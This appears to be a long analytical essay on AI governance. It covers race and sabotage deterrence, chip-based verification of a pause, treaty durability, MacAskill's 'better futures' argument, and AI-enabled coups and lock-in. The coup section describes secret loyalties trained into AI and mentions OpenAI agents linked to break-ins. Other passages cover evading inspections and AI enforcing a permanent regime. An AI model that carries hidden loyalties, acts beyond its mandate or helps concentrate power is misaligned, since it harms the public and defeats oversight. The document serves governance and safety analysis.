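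Countries have often started preventive wars because they expected to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues think such a war over AI is unlikely for now, because leaders mostly regard superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop a smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

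This weakens the best argument for building a lead and using it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential 2024 essay on racing China, argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for extra alignment work and let Washington negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not wait quietly while the United States pulled ahead. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home, and the present administration has shown little interest in alignment. Unlike the last objection, which concerns one government, the first applies to any lead large enough to frighten a rival.

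Rivals would rather share safety research, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. The same reasoning applies to alignment, and it answers part of Trump's objection to opening up while ahead. But unlike the locks, methods for making AI follow instructions also tend to make the technology more useful. Sharing alignment research may therefore improve a rival's products, so a government would have to choose what to share.

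### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries can already make this threat, and they want governments to make it more stable by stating the steps of escalation clearly and building data centres away from cities.

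The threat wouldn't have to be very reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a country whose rival pauses gets a payoff of 0.57 if it races and 0.50 if it pauses too. If sabotage would reduce the racing country's payoff to 0, a 13 percent chance of success is enough to make pausing the better choice. A country could also pause without worrying that a rival would cheat and win.

Carrying out the threat makes sense only if it is very unlikely to start a war. Suppose an attack was certain to succeed and would restore the mutual pause's payoff of 0.50, but might start a war that lowered the attacker's payoff by 10. Since the attacker could join the race for 0.28 instead, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of war was below about 2 percent. A cyberattack that the other side couldn't trace might carry a risk that low, but an air strike on a nuclear power almost certainly wouldn't.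 A rival that understood this would fear only the milder kinds of sabotage, which it could prepare for by keeping copies of its models and spreading its work over many sites.

Critics disagree about how serious these problems are. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, while David Abecassis of MIRI has looked for changes that would make the deterrent meet its own conditions. One problem is that AI improves gradually, with no obvious line to cross like the launch of a nuclear weapon. A government might strike too early, at an ordinary product, or wait until the rival's AI could defend itself.

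Clearer signals would help with this, because the threat works best if each country can see how quickly the other's AI is improving. But that knowledge is also the most likely to convince a government that it has to attack now.

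## Could restraint be checked, and how long would it last

A country that would prefer a mutual pause may still race if it fears that its rival will cheat. Verification has to remove that fear without requiring either side to trust the other. Most proposals rely on tracking the chips used to train frontier models, because these are scarce, expensive and hard to hide, while anyone can copy a model or an algorithm.

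Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can manufacture them. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres are also easy to spot. Satellites can see the buildings, and 100,000 H100s with cooling draw about 140 megawatts, which is more power than 100,000 American homes use. Small clusters are harder to detect, since sixteen H100s draw only about as much power as two or three electric cars charging at home.

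### From counting chips to checking their use

The first step is to count the chips that already exist. Sales records show where most of them went, and governments can check these against satellite images and electricity use. In Plan A, as summarized by a consultant in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first, and within a year inspectors account for every holding above about 2,800. About 1 percent of sales can't be traced, mostly because of smuggling. Satellites find half of those chips, and governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

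All of this is possible today, but breaches of export controls show that such limits can be evaded. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found clear evidence that a breach of American controls had given firms in China's military industry access to much greater computing power. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. An agreement would give inspectors access that export officials lack, but a government that wanted to cheat could help smugglers.

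The second step, controlling new chips, is the easiest. Inspectors at the factories would make sure each chip went to a licensed buyer. Alexander thinks this would only tighten existing controls, but the case of TSMC's dies shows that someone has to check who the buyer really is.

Next, the chips have to be in data centres that the other side can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is already in large data centres that owners could declare, so most chips wouldn't have to move. A chip could also confirm its rough location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. It would sign its replies with a secret key, and engineers still need to ensure that nobody can extract the key and fake the location.

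The last step is to confirm what the chips are doing, which requires equipment that nobody has yet built at scale. If a pause lets companies keep serving customers, inspectors have to be able to distinguish that work from training. One way is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training on many machines requires them to share huge updates, while answering a customer mostly means sending text. At 10 megabytes a second, a single update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take 28 hours. But developers are working on training methods that share updates less often, so this limit could become less effective.

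Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic with devices called network taps and re-run a random sample of the computations. If they re-ran one in a thousand, a company that ran 1,000 forbidden computations would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one that ran 5,000 would have a chance of over 99 percent. But inspectors might have to see the model's code and customers' messages to know whether a computation was forbidden, and companies would be very reluctant to show these to a foreign government. Inspectors could also miss a small hidden cluster that trains on practice material a model has legally produced in a monitored data centre.

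Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists basic questions engineers still have to answer, such as whether a tapped optical cable carries a strong enough signal and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration that restricts an existing data centre to serving customers. According to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, parts of that work have begun. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is a little more cautious and concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made".

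Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, as Scher and colleagues propose in MIRI's draft. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

### What a hidden project could do

Alexander expects inspectors under Plan A to locate 98.5 percent of a country's existing chips, and a hidden project using the rest to need more than a decade. *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan's supplement, gives an 80 percent chance that the most China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, the top of that range would be about 14 percent of its own chips, roughly nine times the 1.5 percent that Alexander expects inspectors to miss.

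The difference matters because a project's speed depends on how many chips it has. In Plan A's story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million, half of them doing AI research. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the hidden project, with a two-hundredth of the world's research chips, would work at a fourteenth of the world's speed and take 14 years to do a year's work. With 2.8 million chips, the top of the supplement's range, it would take six years. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible for the project in the story but optimistic for the largest one that the supplement considers likely.

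A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the plan as giving a secret Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of victory and judging it not worth attempting. The commenter argues that China would benefit from slowing America down even if the project failed. That is a good reason to expect some cheating, but it doesn't show that the cheating would succeed, and China would lose the benefit if the United States discovered the project and went back to racing.

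MIRI's draft is far stricter, with limits of 16 unmonitored H100s and 10^24 operations per training run. Plan A's hidden project could finish a run of that size in 33 minutes. The plans differ so much because Plan A lets inspected companies keep improving their models, so a slow secret project falls further behind. Under MIRI's halt nobody else moves forward, and even slow progress would eventually put the cheat ahead. Scher and colleagues therefore want to use intelligence agencies, police, surprise inspections and whistleblowers to find clusters that satellites can't see. The search would probably miss some, but a few small clusters would take years to do anything dangerous, as long as algorithms don't improve much.

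### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Better algorithms are the most serious technical threat to both plans, because they make hidden chips more useful and inspectors can't confiscate knowledge. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after five years 500,000 hidden chips could do what about 120 million could have done at the start. That is more than all the research chips in Plan A's scenario when the deal begins. Plan A therefore includes measures to slow work on algorithms, and MIRI's plan would ban much of it.

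A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed allowing only researchers with security clearances to work on advanced AI, and stationing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that if the laboratories discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, both governments would know the method and each could use it secretly. Chip inspections would no longer help, and the agreement would survive only if each government was too afraid of superintelligence to build it.

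Cheaper hardware has a similar effect but takes longer. Alexander thinks that stopping the trend entirely could require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

### New START and the Iran deal

Political change can end an agreement even when the inspections work. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

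The Iran nuclear deal did not last as long. Iran and six world powers agreed on it in July 2015, and its main limits took effect in January 2016. The limits were meant to ensure that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States left anyway in May 2018, under a new president, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019.

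Neither agreement ended because a country had secretly built a bomb that inspectors missed. This suggests that a pause could fail for reasons better chip monitoring wouldn't prevent, such as an election or a war over an unrelated issue. But two agreements are too few to estimate how often such agreements collapse, and governments that feared superintelligence might try harder to maintain a pause.

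The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. New START left the United States and Russia with enough warheads to destroy each other, so a few hidden ones would have changed little, whereas a small secret lead in AI might grow into a large one. Unlike a missile, a data centre has many uses, and it can switch from serving hospitals to training a forbidden model within a day. Training may also leave only a file, without the physical traces that inspectors can sample after uranium enrichment.

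A violation would also be harder to recognise than a missile launch. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that both sides can detect a launch, and each knows the other can, whereas a warning of a violation would depend on a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that something might have happened. A government might hesitate to end an agreement on such evidence, and a rival that expected this would be more tempted to cheat.

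### Why the time to respond gets shorter

The Iran deal's one-year margin was meant to give other countries time to act if Iran broke the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same idea to AI and finds that the margin shrinks during a pause, even if both sides comply.

Gan imagines a leader six months ahead of a follower. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets about 81 percent of its progress from copying the leader and it soon has little left to copy. If both stop, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep adding chips, which on Gan's assumptions doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year therefore closes that gap in less time than one that starts on the first day.

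Whether it would cheat depends on the chance of getting caught in time. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a kept agreement, 3.2 from successful cheating and 1 from an open race, which is also what it gets if the other side catches it in time and restarts. If p is the chance of that, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, or p ≥ 32%

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32 percent chance, and faster inspection costs more.

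| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that still deters cheating | Value of the agreement after paying for inspection (a race is worth 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

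After 18.9 months, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspection would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would mean that neither country signed at all. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after catching the other cheating, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the baseline cost of inspection.

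Deterring a government from cheating is also easier than stopping one that tries. A government that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of getting caught would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much inspection at the start, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

### What a pause would achieve if both sides kept it

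Gan also calculates the risk of catastrophe, assuming that countries use the pause for safety research and comply throughout. In the first column of results, the first country to complete the takeoff period is assumed to somehow end the danger from the other. In the second, both countries are assumed to complete it. The third is the same as the first, except that the full-speed takeoff period is doubled to 36 months.

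| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both finish | Slower takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Leader alone pauses for about 12 months | 29% | 94% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | Not reported | 10% |

Like the figures in Gan's main paper, these percentages come from a calibrated scenario and are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The second column shows how much the risk depends on whether the follower goes on to finish its own, less careful programme. If it does, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

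A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly lower than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, since a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

Restraint could probably last through a 24-month pause, because from about month 17 the planned restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up, so cheating would gain it little. A 36-month pause would be dangerous from month 18.9 to about month 32, when a country that cheated would have enough time to catch up and inspection would cost too much. The 2.3 percent figure therefore depends on cheaper inspection or a better agreement. If both countries also agreed to match each other's safety research and let inspectors check it, the dangerous period would not start until month 25.5.

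Timing may matter less than this suggests. In Gan's scenario, the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

The example assumes a 40 percent risk that racing would kill everyone, half the scenario's own figure. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. An agreement would hold only from about month 6, when safety research would have made a race less deadly, until month 10.

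### What each path would have to check

A worldwide halt needs the most thorough inspection for the longest time. MIRI's version has no planned restart that would discourage late cheating, so the time to respond to cheating would keep shrinking unless governments also stopped adding chips. Even then, better algorithms could shrink it further. The draft would let its council cap chip production, and Gan's model suggests that this power should be central to the plan.

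The problem is harder under Plan A because it adds data centres for years and then halts for about five more. Inspection would have to get cheaper faster than the response time shrinks. The project's research list includes two inventions that might make this possible, lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect a system without revealing its secrets, but a treaty signed in 2029 couldn't rely on either working. Destroying the added chips if the deal collapsed would help only if each side discovered the cheating in time.

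National limits on the pace of AI development are much easier to enforce than international ones. A government can order its own companies to open their records and punish them if they refuse, so it doesn't need foreign inspectors or tamper-proof chips. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* treats independent audits, which METR is already trying out, as the likely fallback if full openness proves impossible.

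Even a well-enforced national limit can do harm if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 97 percent, and a required delay before new models may help with research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late, so the follower can narrow the gap when the models are most dangerous. Fixing the shares of compute at 5 percent for stronger models and 25 percent for safety lowers the risk to 41 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. For a country acting alone, fixed shares look safer as well as being easier to audit.

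Acceleration needs no agreement, but an American lead depends partly on export controls, which use the same sales records and inspections that verifying a pause would. IFP wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips go, and Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. A government that intends to race could do both without slowing down. If the monitoring equipment takes one or two years to develop, as Alexander expects, a president who wants the option of a verified pause in 2029 would need that work to begin by 2027 or 2028.

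## Would surviving the transition be enough

People could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still end up with a much worse future than they could have had. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, that preventing this deserves roughly as much effort as preventing extinction. If he is right, the path with the lowest risk of extinction isn't necessarily the best one.

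### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as a product:

expected value = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe this century, and F is how good the future will be if people avoid it. The best future people could realistically reach counts as 1, and extinction counts as 0.

Suppose S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Keeping the risk but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much value as removing the risk altogether.

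The ratio between the two losses is S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F, so it depends heavily on both estimates.

| Chance of survival | F = 10% | F = 50% | F = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 891 | 99 | 11 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90 percent, belong near the bottom row. They can accept MacAskill's argument and still prioritize survival. His argument applies most to people who expect alignment to go well, including many supporters of acceleration.

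The ratio measures only how big each problem is. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that people may be unable to improve the long-run future, so he claims only that the two goals are comparable.

The 10 percent figure is also stranger than it looks, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles. A future is worth a tenth of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Hardly anyone living in a pleasant world would take that gamble, so MacAskill and Moorhouse need a good argument that such a world could fall so far short of the best one.

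### Why a great future might be a narrow target

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a hypothetical "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, very little suffering and a restored natural world. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even this society could have lost most of the value it could have achieved, through a moral mistake its members never noticed. Most societies since the invention of farming have had slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, which often seemed normal even to the victims. Today people keep tens of billions of animals in miserable conditions on farms.

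Digital minds could be the next such case. If they can have good or bad lives and people treat them as property, most of the beings in the future might have far worse lives than they could. But if they get the vote and multiply faster than people, they will soon outvote everyone else. Each policy is unsafe on at least one reasonable moral view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest value might work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A society that scored 100 percent on four factors and 10 percent on the fifth would average 82 percent but be worth 10 percent of the maximum. If five factors each varied at random between 0 and 1, the average future would be worth about 3 percent of the maximum. This assumes the factors are independent, which seems doubtful, because a society that thinks carefully about animals would probably think carefully about digital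 minds too. If all five scores always matched, the average would be 17 percent.

The size of a future society also matters, because people could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation puts to good use, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible. But this view also implies that people should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this can seem fanatical. Views that limit how much value the future can contain avoid this result, but they argue that most such views still set a high bar for a near-best future, because putting even a tiny share of resources to bad uses can greatly reduce the total value.

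Even if very few possible futures are great, reaching one could be likely if enough people tried to work out what it would be like. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for them.

A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* thought society would probably miss any ideal it steered towards, and preferred to improve it step by step. This is sensible, and MacAskill's practical goal is close to it. He wants people to reach "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make big decisions thoughtfully with most options still open. Moorhouse added in the thread that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be wildly better than the present.

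### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs other people's help. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They describe three dangers:

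- A head of government or a chief executive could openly deploy AI systems that obey only that person.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army or a ministry later comes to depend on.
- A few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

Alignment doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system would follow the kind of order the Soviet troops refused. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to search models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. The search would be difficult, since OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agents were doing before July's break-ins, even though nobody had designed those agents to hide anything.

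### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone taking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how this could happen. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need soldiers and taxpayers. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls supply more than four fifths of federal revenue.

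If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some governments do with oil, and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Each step towards this could look sensible. A company that kept human managers after its competitors had switched to AI would lose business, and a minister who ignored AI advice would make worse decisions. People would still vote, but AI would increasingly write the news they read and draft the laws they voted on.

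The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear. He predicts that within five to twenty years people may "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Critics can reply that aligned AI advisers would warn people about all this, and that voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. That could work, but voters would have to act early. A general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers, and a government that no longer depended on its citizens could later take back what it had given them.

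### How a bad outcome could become permanent

Sceptics of the *Better Futures* argument say that the effects of today's choices will fade, as those of most past choices have. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that past regimes fell because rulers died, successors had other ideas, inventions upset the balance of power or rivals invaded. Advanced AI could weaken all of these causes of change, which would make lock-in much more likely.

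Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could train an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution, then put that system in charge of robot police and soldiers. It could store copies in many places and regularly reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. The rulers might live indefinitely. They could also design new citizens, most of them digital, to approve of the regime, so a permanent dictatorship might contain hardly any unhappy subjects.

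A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. If it was very likely to hold power for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime could last forever this way only if each stage were safer than the one before. If it had a 10 percent chance of losing power at every stage, it would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. If that risk halved at each stage, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent and so on, the regime would have an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. MacAskill gives good reasons to think that AI would make power more secure, but nobody knows whether the risk would fall quickly enough.

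### Which path leaves power in too few hands

A safer path can still be the worse choice if the future it leads to is bad enough. Suppose racing gives a 60 percent chance of survival and a governed pace gives 90 percent. The governed pace is better unless the future after surviving it would be worth less than two thirds as much as the future after surviving a race. So supporters of racing who accept that it is more dangerous have to show that slowing down would make the future after survival much worse.

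Supporters of acceleration argue that licences, inspectors and treaties give power to governments and large companies, while competition spreads it. They also say that if somebody has to come first, a democracy is the best candidate. MacAskill's account of lock-in gives this claim about democracy some support, because he thinks the liberal values of the American founders could last for an extremely long time if the United States came first and built AI-run institutions on them.

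But competition protects people only while no competitor gets far ahead, which is what each side in a race is trying to do. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one side can win, and that a decisive victory could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy. MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive if AI improves itself fast enough. The winner's own citizens would then depend on the good intentions of whoever controlled its AI. A race also leaves the least time to decide who should own and tax AI before it replaces most workers. Accelerationists answer that growth would make everyone richer sooner, which is plausible, but people without influence would have no way to protect their wealth.

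A worldwide halt needs strong enforcement for a long time. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would supervise the world's advanced chips and could bomb data centres as a last resort. Such power could be abused, but supporters can reply that a halt would keep most of the tools for making a tyranny permanent out of everyone's hands. Human inspectors grow old, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. This is a strong reply, and it means that a bad council enforcing a halt would be easier to overthrow than a bad superpower with an obedient superintelligence.

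A halt would also protect workers' influence, but only partly, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code by September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

MacAskill also gives survival less weight because he thinks a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated and unlikely to flourish afterwards. That may be true of a world that escapes by luck, but a world that negotiated a halt and kept to it would have shown an unusual ability to cooperate.

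How people used a pause would matter as much as the pause itself. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* was surprised that MacAskill would rather pause later, and wanted a pause now so that people could learn how to make AI competent at moral philosophy before relying on its advice. Another replied that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with such work, and would choose an international pause two years from now over one today. That preference makes sense if nobody gains decisive power during those two years. The same participant worried that arguing over dates could prevent any pause.

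Managed development risks giving incumbents too much power, and regulatory capture is only the commercial side of that problem. Anthropic's halt to the general release of new frontier models makes sense as a safety measure, but it widens the gap between what insiders and the public can use, which is one of the dangers Davidson and his co-authors describe. Amodei's best answer is embedded evaluators, who would see what the company does with its strongest models. Plan A's publication rule goes further, because it would let outsiders look for hidden loyalties in the models. A nine-month research lag would narrow the gap, because customers could usually use a new model before the company's own researchers.

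Plan A would give little say to the nearly four fifths of the world's people who live outside the United States and China. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that their countries would join as observers with almost no voting power, in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. He says these countries couldn't do much with AI anyway. That explains why the two powers could impose the deal, but it doesn't show that other countries should accept it. Later, each country would give its AIs its own values or leave this to companies and individuals, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts. Bargaining could give many moral views a share of the future, but the weakest parties would start with little to offer, and the result might be very hard to change.

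### Should people hand decisions to AI

Plan A would eventually hand limited authority to AI systems. In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever do this. The dispute began on 25 November with the report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It cites people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI.

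Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February Amodei said people would want to turn decisions over to AI where lives or safety depend on them. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he has said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

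Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference. He said that he and Greg Brockman, who was on stage with him, both wanted to prevent a handover, whether accidental or deliberate (Сизов, 2026, *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*). Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

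Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him saying that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it finish a task alone, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would still sometimes slow or stop its use to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors without enough supervision.

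He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

His distinction between governing and doing tasks works for cars and cancer drugs, but not for an economy in which AI decides who gets what, because deciding that is a form of governing. It also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, since in Kulveit's account people lose their influence one task at a time. Wang's and Altman's statements don't prevent it either, because their companies also sell AI that does people's work.

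Altman's proposed limits on superintelligence are more specific. Landymore quotes him saying that they could also rise as "human capabilities grow". Such limits could help people keep understanding the systems around them. They would do less to protect workers' jobs, because AI could replace workers without being smarter than they are.

People who favour handing over some decisions also point to self-driving cars. They argue that if AI clearly causes fewer deaths than human drivers do, refusing to use it means more people die. But engineers can measure crashes over millions of journeys, and a passenger can go back to driving the next day. Nobody can run millions of trials of government by AI, and a society that had handed over its army and courts might be unable to take them back. A government could lower that risk by handing over one narrow power for a fixed term, provided it kept enough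 trained people to resume the job when the term ended.
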